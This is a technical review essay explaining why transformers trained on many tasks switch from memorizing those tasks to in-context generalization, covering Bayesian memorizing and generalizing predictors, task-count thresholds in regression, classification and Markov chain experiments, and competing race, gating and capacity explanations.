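# Why transformers trained on many tasks generalize in context instead of memorizing: learning speed and competition between solutions

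## The two solutions and the facts to be explained

In-context learning is when a neural network solves a task using information in its input, without changing its weights. For example, a language model learns in context when it reads three English words with their French translations and then translates a fourth. This ability is most useful on tasks that were not in the training data. A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, may memorize the fixed set of tasks it is trained on, or it may learn a general method that also works on new tasks. Which happens depends heavily on the number of tasks in the set.

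A transformer represents each token in a sequence (a word, number or other symbol) as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at others and retrieves information from those that match, by content or by position. Feedforward layers then transform the vector at each position separately. Heads and feedforward layers both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, and the network computes its prediction from that vector after the last layer. A circuit is a set of heads and feedforward layers that together carry out one computation. The best-known example is the induction head, a two-layer attention circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts what followed them.

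Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next item in its training sequences. The loss is usually the squared error for numbers, and for symbols it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. The loss does not measure performance on tasks outside the training set.

### The common experiment

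Nobody knows how to divide a large text corpus into tasks and count them, so most work on this question uses small transformers and artificial data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the experiment. The experimenter draws K tasks once from a broad distribution over tasks and trains the network only on those K. At each training step, the experimenter picks tasks at random from the K and generates new sequences from them. After training, the experimenter tests the network separately on new sequences from the K training tasks and on sequences from tasks newly drawn from the broad distribution.

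Since the sequences are new at every step, the network is unlikely to see any of them twice, as *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) points out for its version of the setup. Storing sequences would therefore not help, but the network can store the tasks. A network that memorizes in this sense still uses its context, but only to identify which of the K stored tasks the sequence comes from.

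Both outcomes have an exact description as Bayesian predictors. A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior, a set of probabilities over the possible tasks, and updates them on the evidence in the context. It then averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by the updated probabilities. Let *s* be the context so far, *x* the next item and *w* the parameters that define a task. The memorizing solution has a discrete prior, with probability 1/K on each training task and zero on everything else:

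$$p_{\text{mem}}(x \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(w_k \mid s)\; p(x \mid w_k, s)$$

The generalizing solution has a continuous prior, namely the broad distribution from which the experimenter drew the pool:

$$p_{\text{gen}}(x \mid s) = \int p(w \mid s)\; p(x \mid w, s)\; dw$$

The second formula does not include the K training tasks, so a network that implements it does equally well on those tasks and on new ones.

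### An example with coins

Suppose the training pool holds two coins, one with a heads probability of 0.2 and one with 0.8. This is a small case of Wurgaft and colleagues' "Balls & Urns" setting, in which the network is shown balls drawn from an urn and must predict the next color. The broad distribution is uniform over heads probabilities between 0 and 1.

A coin comes up heads 3 times in 4 tosses. This sequence has probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under the 0.8 training coin and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 under the 0.2 coin, a ratio of 16 to 1. The memorizing solution therefore assigns 94% probability to the 0.8 coin and predicts heads with probability 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2, or about 0.765. The generalizing solution has a uniform prior, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary head and tail to the count, so it predicts heads with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.667. If the coin came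 from the training pool, 0.765 is correct, because 76.5% of training sequences that start with 3 heads in 4 tosses continue with heads. The generalizing solution's prediction is too low in this case, so its loss is higher.

Now suppose a new coin has a heads probability of 0.6 and shows 60 heads in 100 tosses. The 0.8 coin is now 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times more likely than the 0.2 coin, so the memorizing solution predicts 0.80. The generalizing solution predicts 61/102, or 0.598. More tosses will bring the generalizing solution's prediction closer to 0.6, while the memorizing solution's prediction will stay at 0.80. On this coin, the memorizing solution's average log loss on the next toss is 0.778, which is worse than the 0.693 from learning nothing and always answering one half.

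On the training coins, by contrast, the two solutions end up making similar predictions. After 80 heads in 100 tosses of the 0.8 coin, the generalizing solution predicts 0.794. Memorizing helps mostly early in the sequence, when there is little evidence. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) make the more general point that identifying one of K known tasks takes a shorter context than estimating a task from the data alone.

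### The puzzle

For any finite K, the memorizing solution minimizes the training loss. Training sequences come from K tasks picked with equal probability, so a predictor that assumes exactly this has the correct probabilities, and no other predictor can have a lower average loss. A network that fully optimized its objective would therefore treat every new task as one of the old ones. Yet trained networks do generalize when K is above a certain value, the task-count threshold. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call this paradoxical and conclude that any generalization must come from a failure to reach the optimum.

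For coins, the two solutions are nearly the same once there are a few dozen training tasks, since that many biases spread between 0 and 1 leave no large gaps. But tasks with many parameters have a much larger space to cover, and networks generalize at values of K where the ideal memorizing solution still fails badly on new tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues ask three questions. Why does a network ever learn a solution with a higher training loss? If it lacks the capacity to memorize, why does it learn the solution that matches the true source of the tasks rather than one of the many other imperfect solutions? And why does it sometimes learn that solution first and lose it later in training, an effect called transience?

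### The threshold in regression

The standard demonstration comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. A task in their experiment is a vector *w* of eight numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The network sees up to 16 examples, each an input *x* with a target *y* equal to *w*·*x* plus noise, and predicts the target for the next input. The attraction of this setting is that both solutions have closed formulas. Each first estimates the vector and then applies it to the new input:

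$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k w_k, \quad \pi_k \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_k^{\top} x_j)^2\Big)$$

$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

The first formula averages the K stored vectors, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples; σ² is the noise variance. The second is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with the coefficients pulled towards zero; *X* and *y* contain the inputs and targets seen so far. Raventós and colleagues could therefore compare a trained network's predictions with those of both formulas to see which it resembled.

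They trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps at each of many values of K. Up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, it matched the memorizing solution on the training tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression, and its training loss rose above the lowest achievable value. So for a fixed amount of training, the crossover was smooth rather than sharp.

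Raventós and colleagues found the threshold by giving the network more sequences per task. Between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data favored memorization, as one would expect for any fixed number of tasks. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks upwards, it instead brought the predictions closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new tasks. The reversal occurred at the same number of tasks whether they doubled the training steps or the batch size. For a smaller network the threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training it for 2 million steps did not move it. They infer that with unlimited data per task the crossover would become a sudden jump. They concede that this inference rests on finite training runs, and Wurgaft and colleagues dispute it for high task counts.

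Several checks by Raventós and colleagues suggest that these networks were not just memorizing imprecisely. They tested the networks on vectors halfway between two training vectors, far from anything in the pool. The network trained on 2⁵ tasks failed there, as the memorizing solution does, while the one trained on 2¹⁵ did as well as ridge regression. They also replaced each stored vector in the memorizing solution with a small Gaussian cloud of the best possible width, and the trained network still beat this blurred version on new tasks. When they raised the dimension of the vectors from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶, although the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks above the threshold learned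 the best estimator for that distribution instead. These results are good evidence that the networks had learned the general method, but they do not show how training produced it. Raventós and colleagues suggest only that training has some implicit regularization, meaning a preference for certain solutions that is not part of the loss.

### Chance near the threshold

Half a year earlier, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had seen a similar transition with images. They made each task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with one random matrix and applying one shuffle to the ten labels. Their transformers needed to train on at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks before they could learn an unseen one from examples.

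To look at the transition more closely, Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer 32 times at each of several task counts, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. The final training losses fell into two clusters, one of networks that memorized and one of networks that generalized, with almost nothing in between. Near 6,000 tasks, the seed determined which cluster a run ended in. At larger counts, every run generalized. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, later found the same split in a different classification experiment, so it is not specific to scrambled digits. But when Kirsch and colleagues used pictures of clothing instead of digits, they saw a much smoother change.

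In the digit experiment, the generalizing runs had lower training loss than the memorizing runs. This is consistent with the argument that memorizing is optimal, because that argument concerns an ideal predictor that has stored all K tasks perfectly. A real network of fixed size becomes less able to store or identify the tasks as their number grows, and the loss of the memorizing runs rose accordingly. The explanations disagree over whether the loss that memorizing could reach in principle, the loss it reaches in practice, or neither determines which solution the network learns.

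### What counts as a task

The experiments share a design but not a unit. The table sets out four of them.

| Experiment | One task | Memorizing solution | Generalizing solution | Generalization begins near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item classification (Nguyen and Reddy) | A random vector (the item) with one of two labels | Recall the item's label from the weights | Copy the label of the matching item in the context | 10⁴ pairs |
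| Linear regression (Raventós and colleagues) | A vector of eight coefficients | Average the stored vectors by fit | Ridge regression | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ vectors |
| Scrambled digits (Kirsch and colleagues) | One scrambling of pixels and labels | Identify a stored scrambling | Learn the classes from the examples | 6,000 to 8,192 scramblings |
| Markov chains (Park and colleagues) | A table of transition probabilities between ten states | Identify the chain and use its stored table | Count the transitions in the context | 2⁶ chains |

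The task counts in the last column are not comparable because the tasks, networks and lengths of training differ. A ten-state chain has 90 free parameters, a regression vector has eight, and an item in the classification experiment has a single binary label. Park and colleagues took their count after only 839 training steps.

In experiments with Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the present one, a network can use either the frequencies of single states or the frequencies of transitions between states. It can use each kind of statistic to memorize or to generalize, which makes four strategies. The induction head is the circuit that generalizes from transitions. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the task is a topic, a hidden source from which the training documents come.

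In classification, unlike the other task families, the generalizing solution gives up little or nothing in training loss. Each sequence contains many item-label pairs, always including a labeled copy of the item to be classified, so reading the label from the context is as accurate as remembering it. This leaves the milder puzzle of why the network learns one good solution and not the other. Answering from the remembered label is called in-weights learning. Nguyen and Reddy measure it by removing the copy, so that only the weights can help, and they measure in-context learning with items the network has never seen.

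"Task diversity" has two main meanings in this literature, as Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. In the experiments above, it means task count, the number of tasks of one kind in the pool, such as the number of regression vectors. In other work, a "task" is a whole function class, such as linear or quadratic regression, and diversity means task variety, the number of different classes. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) uses this second meaning and finds that mixing several kinds of task shortens the loss plateau, the long stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls. A pool can have a high task count and no variety, as in the regression experiment, so a result about one does not carry over to the other.

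### Four explanations

Nguyen and Reddy argue that separate circuits in the network race to learn the two solutions. In their account, memorizing takes longer when there are more tasks, so above the threshold the generalizing solution is learned first. Gibson and colleagues argue that a capacity limit also plays a role alongside the race. This limit bounds how many tasks a network can store and retrieve, however long it trains, and has its own, higher threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the facts by a trade-off between loss and complexity, in which training favors simple solutions at first and moves to the more complex memorizing solution only once its lower loss outweighs the added complexity, which takes longer as K grows. Turnbull and Simon hold that there is only one solution, learned from simple to complex, and that the generalizing solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing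 one.

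## A race between two circuits

Nguyen and Reddy argue for a race using the item-classification experiment, in which a network can recall a label from its weights or copy it from the context. Whichever part of the network finishes learning first removes most of the error the other part would have learned from. Adding items slows memorization but not learning to copy, and they use this difference to derive a formula for the threshold, which makes their account testable.

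### The network

Each of the K items is a random vector of 63 numbers with a random label, +1 or −1. A training sequence contains N = 100 labeled items followed by the target, which is an unlabeled copy of one of them. The network must classify the target.

The transformer has one attention layer followed by a three-layer feedforward network. The feedforward network receives both the target and whatever the attention layer retrieved from the context. The target is enough for recall, and the retrieved content is enough for copying if the attention layer retrieved the right item.

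This network never learned to copy when the number of pairs was far below the threshold of about 10⁴. When the number was far above it, the network learned only to copy, and its accuracy on new items stayed at chance for a long stretch of training, then jumped to nearly perfect.

### A model with two numbers

Even this small transformer is too complicated to solve on paper, so Nguyen and Reddy replaced it with what they call a minimal model, which rests on two assumptions.

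They first assume that recall and copying happen in separate places and that their results add up. A feedforward network uses only the target to produce a score, *z*_mem. An attention head uses the context to produce another, *z*_att. The model's probability for the label +1 is σ(*z*_mem + *z*_att), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability. A total score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a score of 3 gives 95%.

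They also assume that only two numbers in the attention head matter for learning. One is the attention sharpness β, which controls how strongly the head favors items that resemble the target. The other is the readout weight *w*, which controls how much the retrieved labels count:

$$z_{\text{att}} = w \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\, \ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot x_{\text{target}}}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta\, x_k \cdot x_{\text{target}}}}$$

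Here ℓ_j is the label of item *j* and *a_j* is its share of the attention. Random vectors with many components are nearly perpendicular, so the product *x_j* · *x*_target is about 1 for the copy of the target and about 0 for every other item. The copy therefore gets about e^β/(e^β + N − 1) of the attention. With N = 100, this is 1% at β = 0, 7% at β = 2, 60% at β = 5 and 92% at β = 7. The head has learned to copy once β and *w* are both large.

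Nguyen and Reddy postulated this model, rather than deriving it from the transformer, because it seemed to contain the essential operations. They then trained it to see whether it behaved like the transformer, and it did. The model has a sharp threshold in K, and it abruptly learns to copy after a long wait.

### Why copying takes so long to learn

Both β and *w* start close to zero. For small values of the two, the average loss is approximately

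$$\mathcal{L} \approx \big\langle \log(1 + e^{-\phi}) \big\rangle - \frac{c_1}{N}\Big(e^{\beta} w - \frac{c_2 w^2}{2}\Big)$$

In this formula, φ is the feedforward network's score in favor of an item's correct label, and the angle brackets denote an average over the K items. The first term is the loss of the feedforward network on its own. The second is the attention head's entire contribution, which is small at first because it is divided by N.

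The quantity c₁ is the average probability that the feedforward network gives to the wrong label. It starts at about ½, when the network is guessing, and falls to 0 when it has memorized every item. The quantity c₂ also depends only on the feedforward network, and rises from about ½ to 1 as the network memorizes more items.

Gradient descent changes each parameter at a speed proportional to the slope of the loss, which gives two equations:

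$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\big), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

Time *t* is proportional to the number of training steps, by a constant that the theory does not specify. At the start, *w* grows at a rate of about c₁/N, or 0.005 per unit of time, while β barely changes because its growth rate is proportional to *w*. As *w* grows, β starts to grow too. Each increase in β then makes both variables grow faster through the factor e^β, so progress is very slow for a long time and then very fast.

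Training first makes *w* positive because the target is a random pick from the context, so it is more likely to have the label that is more common there. If 55 of the 100 items have the label +1, the target has it with probability 55%. A head that spreads its attention evenly and has a small positive *w* therefore does slightly better than chance, even before it can find the copy of the target. Once *w* is positive, the sharpness β can only rise.

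To find how long all this takes, Nguyen and Reddy drop the term c₂*w*, which is negligible near the start. Dividing the first equation by the second then gives d*w*/dβ = 1/*w*, so the quantity *w*²/2 − β stays constant during training. If *w* starts at zero and β at β₀, it follows that *w* = √(2(β − β₀)). Putting this into the second equation leaves an equation for β alone:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{c_1}{N}\sqrt{2(\beta - \beta_0)}\; e^{\beta}$$

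Integrating from β₀ to infinity gives the moment at which the head learns to copy:

$$N\sqrt{2\pi}\; e^{-\beta_0} \approx I_K(t), \qquad I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\, dt'$$

If there are infinitely many items, the feedforward network can memorize nothing, so c₁ stays at ½, *I_K*(*t*) equals *t*, and the acquisition time is N√(2π)e^(−β₀). With N = 100, this is about 277 time units for β₀ = −0.1, 251 for β₀ = 0 and 227 for β₀ = 0.1. By the same equations, a head that starts at β₀ = 0 spends 84% of the acquisition time reaching β = 1, where the copy of the target still receives less than 3% of the attention. The network's accuracy therefore shows no visible change for most of this time.

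### How memorization gets in the way

Memorization slows copying through the factor c₁, which appears in both equations. When the feedforward network gives the correct label 90% probability on average, c₁ is 0.1, and the attention head learns at a fifth of its original speed. At 99%, it learns at a fiftieth. The two parts share no weights in this model and compete only because they share a loss. When most answers are already right, that loss produces only a small gradient for the head.

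Before the jump, the effect runs only from the feedforward network to the head. The head contributes so little to the loss that the network memorizes as fast as it would without the head.

One can think of *I_K*(*t*) as a clock that runs at normal speed while the feedforward network is guessing and slows down as it memorizes. For β₀ = 0, the head learns to copy when this clock reaches 251. If memorization finishes early, the clock stops short of 251 and copying never arrives. The final reading, *I_K*(∞), is Nguyen and Reddy's measure of how long it takes to memorize K items. The network learns to copy only if

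$$N\sqrt{2\pi}\; e^{-\beta_0} < I_K(\infty)$$

A made-up memorization curve shows how sharply this condition separates the outcomes. Let c₁ decay exponentially, as ½e^(−t/T), so that the final reading is T. Without any memorization, the network would learn to copy at time 251. If T is below 251, it never does. If T is 260, it learns to copy at time 865, but if T is 1,000, it does so at about time 289, not much later than without memorization. Only a narrow range of T gives a long delay, so most networks either learn to copy fairly soon or never do.

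### Telling a race from a capacity limit

So far nothing rules out the simpler idea that a network copies when it runs out of room to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy distinguish this from a race by whether *I_K*(*t*) keeps growing forever or levels off.

If the feedforward network cannot store K labels, c₁ never falls to zero, so *I_K*(*t*) never levels off and the head eventually learns to copy, however slowly. The threshold in that case is the smallest K that exceeds the network's capacity. If *I_K*(*t*) does level off, the network has room for all K labels, and the transformer can generalize only because storing them takes longer than learning to copy.

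To apply the criterion, Nguyen and Reddy trained feedforward networks of the same design on memorization alone, with pools of 500 to 50,000 items. In every case c₁ fell fast enough for *I_K* to level off. These networks could also memorize 10⁴ items almost perfectly, which is about the pool size at which the transformer stops memorizing. This is good evidence that the transformer at its threshold still had the capacity to memorize the labels it failed to learn.

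However, the criterion depends on how fast a network memorizes as well as how much it can store. A network whose error fell to zero as slowly as 1/*t* would eventually memorize everything, but its *I_K* would grow without limit, so Nguyen and Reddy would count it as capacity-constrained. A finite training run also cannot prove that *I_K* has levelled off for good.

The data can also keep *I_K* growing. Nguyen and Reddy give the example of a Zipf distribution, in which the *n*th most common item appears 1/*n* as often as the most common one. Rare items then account for most of the loss, and the network does not memorize them. This would explain why earlier experiments with such skewed data favored in-context learning, and the explanation does not depend on the network's capacity.

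### From memorization time to the threshold

The same memorization runs showed how the final clock reading depends on the number of items:

$$I_K(\infty) \propto K^{0.7}$$

Ten times as many items take about five times as long to memorize. The threshold K\* is the value of K at which memorization takes exactly as long as learning to copy, so combining the two results gives

$$K^{*} \propto N^{1/0.7}\, e^{-\beta_0/0.7}$$

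Doubling the context length N doubles the time the attention head takes to learn. For memorization to take twice as long too, K must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. A longer context therefore makes this network more likely to memorize. The extra items are all irrelevant and only make the right one harder for the head to find, whereas a longer context usually helps in-context learning.

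The threshold also depends on β₀, which varies between runs because the starting weights are random. A run with β₀ = −0.1 has a threshold about a third higher than a run with β₀ = 0.1. For any K between the two thresholds, the first run memorizes and the second generalizes. This could explain the two clusters of runs that Kirsch and colleagues found near the threshold in their scrambled-digit experiment, although nobody has measured β₀ in that setting.

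The exponent 0.7 is the weakest part of the derivation. Nguyen and Reddy measured it and say they know of no theory that would predict it. It implies that each item needs fewer presentations when the pool is larger, about half as many for a pool ten times the size. This result is surprising because the labels are random, so learning one gives no information about the others. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) also finds that networks need fewer presentations per image to memorize random labels when the dataset is larger.

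The form of the law may well differ between settings, however. In the image study, the number of presentations per example falls towards a fixed minimum, so for large enough datasets, total memorization time would grow in proportion to K. If the same held for item classification, the threshold would grow in proportion to N instead of N^1.43.

A third form comes from research on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples first and generalizes much later. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fits memorization time with an exponential function of the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Under such a law, memorization slows well before the network is full. The distinction between a race and a capacity limit is then less clear than Nguyen and Reddy's criterion suggests, because a small capacity would affect the outcome by slowing memorization.

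### Tests on the transformer

Nguyen and Reddy derived their predictions from the minimal model but tested them on the original transformer, where nothing forces recall and copying to be separate.

The most demanding test concerned the context length, N. Nguyen and Reddy trained transformers with many combinations of N and K, and for each N found the value of K at which accuracy on new items rose. This threshold grew as N to the power 1.41, close to the predicted exponent of 1/0.7, or 1.43. They had no free parameter to adjust in the prediction, because the 0.7 came from separate networks that had no attention layer and saw no context. The result also counts against a pure capacity explanation. The threshold rises by a factor of more than 2.6 each time the context doubles, but the number of labels that a feedforward network can store has no obvious connection with context length.

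They then tested the attention head's speed in isolation by generating a fresh pool of items at every training step, so the network could not memorize them. They trained roughly a hundred networks at each context length N and recorded when accuracy on new items passed 95%. The median time grew linearly with N, as the formula for the acquisition time predicts. It also grew linearly in a two-layer transformer.

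In these runs a few networks took far longer than the rest. The theory predicts this long tail because acquisition time depends exponentially on β₀, so a bell-shaped spread in β₀ becomes a lopsided spread in time. The tail is weaker evidence for the theory than the exponent is, because many processes with a long wait and a sudden jump produce lopsided waiting times, and Nguyen and Reddy checked the exponential dependence on β₀ only in the simplified equations.

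Near the threshold, they trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random seed. With 9,666 items, most networks either learned to copy fairly early or had not learned to when training stopped at about 450,000 steps. Few learned late, as one would expect if the outcome depends on whether progress toward copying stops just before or just after the point required to learn it.

The last test is my favorite kind of prediction, one that seems to have no bearing on the question until one has the equations — but it needs the clue described above. Suppose every context contains exactly 50 items with each label. The more common label no longer exists, so the head gets no first push. The contribution of the head to the loss becomes

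$$-\frac{c_1}{N}\, w\,\big(e^{\beta} - 1\big)$$

Its slope is zero at the starting point, so the outcome depends on the small random values of *w* and β. If both drift upwards, the head learns to copy as before. If both drift downwards, the head learns a poor substitute that ignores the matching item, averages the other 99, and reverses the answer. This works slightly better than chance because those 99 items always include one more with the wrong label than with the right one.

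Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 transformers for each of several values of K on such balanced sequences, and far fewer learned to copy. Even with 31,336 items, three times the usual threshold, many runs never learned to, and some got stuck at intermediate accuracy. Explanations based on limited capacity or the speed of memorization would not predict this, because balancing the labels doesn't change the items to be memorized. The result supports the equations for the attention head in particular.

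### How far the result reaches

These tests are strong evidence that learning speed sets the threshold in this network. The conclusion is harder to extend to other experiments, mainly because each "task" here is a single item with a one-bit label, which a feedforward network can recall from the target alone. In regression or with Markov chains, the memorizing solution must also use the context. Both solutions then need attention, so it is less natural to assume that they are learned independently.

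The two tasks also differ in how much loss remains once the model has learned the generalizing solution. Copying a label solves the classification task completely, so once the attention head has learned to copy, almost no error is left to drive memorization. In regression, ridge regression leaves some error on the training tasks that gradient descent can still reduce by memorizing them. A race can explain why the generalizing solution appears first in regression, but not why it lasts. Even in classification, Nguyen and Reddy expect memorization to continue slowly and, with enough weight decay on the attention head, to replace copying.

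The theory also has limits within the classification task. The derivation treats different items as exactly perpendicular, but the dot products of random 63-number vectors typically differ from zero by about 0.13. In a long enough context, some wrong item will closely resemble the target. Nguyen and Reddy expect the theory to fail then, but they have not worked out at what context length. They also say that capacity may matter in other settings.

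A similar race appears in different kinds of models. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) studies generative models that can either learn the rule behind their training examples or reproduce the examples. More complex rules took longer to learn, while the time to memorize stayed about the same. If this trend holds, a sufficiently complex rule would take longer to learn than the examples take to memorize, and the model would only memorize. Nguyen and Reddy's longer contexts similarly slow generalization without affecting memorization.

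### Choosing by accuracy

A second formal model reaches some of the same conclusions without a race. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, start with two predictors and ask which of them a network should use for a given input. The in-weights predictor *g* keeps a separate estimate of the label for every possible query and ignores the context. The in-context predictor *h* averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. A gate α, which can take a different value for each input, combines them:

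$$f = \alpha\, g + (1 - \alpha)\, h$$

In the ideal version, α is 1 when *g* has the lower expected error on new data and 0 otherwise.

The two errors behave differently as data accumulate. After *n* examples of the same query, the in-weights predictor's log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by roughly

$$\frac{C - 1}{2} \cdot \frac{\log n}{n}$$

where C is the number of classes. The in-context predictor's loss has a floor that depends on how many labels in the context are irrelevant, because Chan and colleagues put a limit on how sharply it can attend.

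One of their settings has ten classes, eight context items and a correct label that occurs 99.9% of the time. If four of the eight items are irrelevant, their bounds put the in-context loss between about 0.13 and 0.70. The in-weights loss is about 1.05 after 10 examples of the query, 0.22 after 100 and 0.04 after 1,000. The in-weights predictor therefore becomes better somewhere between 20 and 200 examples. With a fixed amount of data, more classes mean fewer examples of each, which favors the in-context predictor.

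A real network has no access to its error on future data, but Chan and colleagues argue that its loss on each new training example is a fair estimate of that error, because it predicts the example before learning from it. They prove that if simple gradient methods update the gate and the in-weights predictor in this way, the average loss approaches that of the best in-weights predictor, and they extend the proof to the best combination of the two. The proof does not account for the time it takes to learn the in-context predictor, which is one of the two learning times in Nguyen and Reddy's race.

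In the model, the gate depends on the input, so one network should be able to use both methods at once. Chan and colleagues tested this with two-layer transformers on ten classes, five of which made up 90% of the data. They varied the number of training examples from 2⁶ to 2²⁰ and measured in-context learning by swapping the labels at test time, so that a network that relied on its weights would answer wrongly. In-context learning disappeared as the dataset grew, and did so at smaller sizes for the common classes. At intermediate sizes, the networks recalled the common classes and still used the context for the rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning persisted in larger datasets. When Chan and colleagues made the items noisier, and so harder to memorize, in-context learning persisted at every size they tried.

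They saw the same loss of in-context learning on rare classes with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, using 20 common classes and 1,603 rare ones. They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where particular people live. Before fine-tuning, the model always gave the city stated in the prompt, even an invented one. Afterwards, it sometimes gave the memorized city instead. This shows that memorized answers can override the context in a real language model, but an experiment with only eight facts does not test the task-count threshold.

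The two theories differ most clearly on Nguyen and Reddy's own task. In that task, the context always contains the right label and the attention head can become as sharp as it needs to, so neither predictor has an advantage in the long run. A gate that compares final accuracy therefore cannot choose between them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this case open and suggest that the outcome may depend on how well each predictor performs partway through training. Nguyen and Reddy's equations describe this intermediate performance. They also explain why the random seed matters near the threshold, which a comparison of final errors does not.

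However, the two ideas are compatible. Gibson and colleagues, who study two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, replace Nguyen and Reddy's sum of scores with a gate between circuits. Gradient descent shifts the gate towards whichever circuit currently predicts better, which reduces the gradient that reaches the other. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits learn, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even when the losing circuit would eventually have been more accurate.

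## Limited capacity and a second threshold

Learning speed can determine which solution the network learns only if the network has room for both, and it may not. The memorizing solution stores a separate record of each training task, so it uses more of the network's weights as K grows, while the generalizing solution uses the same amount for any K. According to the capacity explanation, above some K the records no longer fit, and the network can only learn the generalizing solution.

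Limited capacity would explain why generalization can last, which a difference in learning speed would not. If the network doesn't have room for a record of every task, further training can't store them all. This explanation also predicts that a larger network will need more tasks before it generalizes, and that training for longer will not change the threshold.

It is less clear why a network that is short of room would stop memorizing altogether. It could store some of the tasks and use the general method for the rest, which would give a lower training loss than using it for all of them. With a fixed storage limit, we would therefore expect partial memorization when K exceeds the limit, with the memorized share shrinking gradually as K grows.

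### Model size and training length in regression

Raventós and colleagues trained two main regression networks. The larger has eight layers and represents each position with 128 numbers, while the smaller has four layers and uses 64 numbers per position. By a rough count, the larger network has eight times as many weights. Its threshold is also about eight times higher, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, compared with between 2¹¹ and 2¹² for the smaller network. So far, this is what the capacity explanation predicts.

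Raventós and colleagues then changed one dimension at a time. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but making the large network wider had no effect. They suggest that capacity limits the small network but not the large one. If that is right, something else must set the large network's threshold.

A simple storage limit also doesn't easily explain why the threshold doubled for task vectors twice as long. A network with room for a fixed quantity of numbers could store only half as many 16-number vectors as 8-number vectors, so the threshold should halve. However, the comparison doesn't isolate vector length, because the experiments with longer vectors also used a longer context, more noise and a larger network that could handle 32 dimensions.

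To study training length, Raventós and colleagues tracked how far each small network's predictions were from those of ridge regression. With few tasks, the distance fell, reached a minimum and rose again as the network memorized. The step at which it reached the minimum grew with the number of tasks, K, roughly as K^0.47, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. This pattern held up to 2¹⁰ tasks, but with more than that, the distance was still falling after 2 million steps, when it should have started to rise according to the power law. They take this break as evidence that networks above the threshold were not just slow to memorize. But they concede that their training schedule weakens this evidence, because it lowered the learning rate throughout the second half of every run, and a network whose weights have almost stopped changing cannot show a late return to memorization.

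When Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell consistently, although the networks also predicted less well. Weight decay penalizes large weights without changing the number of weights, so the size of the weights needed to store tasks may matter well before a network is full. Raventós and colleagues also compared networks trained on a fixed pool with networks that received a new vector for every sequence. When the pool had fewer than 2¹³ tasks, the loss rose steeply in the middle of a straight line between the two sets of weights. For large pools there was no such barrier, which suggests that training had led both networks to essentially the same solution.

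### Four strategies for Markov chains

To separate storage from speed, it helps to know which parts of a network do the storing. The most detailed evidence comes from Markov chains, a setting that Park and colleagues proposed because it reproduces many effects that others had found in separate experiments. A two-layer transformer reads sequences of 512 states, each from one of K ten-state chains, with K between 4 and 2,048. The four strategies work as follows, where a chain's table lists its transition probabilities:

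| | Using how often each state occurs | Using which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| **Memorize** | Find the stored chains whose long-run state frequencies fit the context, and use their tables | Find the stored chains whose tables fit the transitions in the context, and use those tables |
| **Generalize** | Predict each state in proportion to its frequency in the context | Predict each state in proportion to how often it has followed the current state |

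Suppose the network has seen 100 states and is now at state 3. State 3 has occurred 10 times before, and state 7 came next 6 of those times. State 7 has occurred 15 times in all. If we add one imaginary occurrence of each of the ten states to the counts, counting single states gives state 7 a probability of (15 + 1)/(100 + 10), or 0.145, and counting transitions gives (6 + 1)/(10 + 10), or 0.35. The two memorizing strategies instead use the probability of moving from state 3 to state 7 in the stored tables, weighted by how well each stored chain fits.

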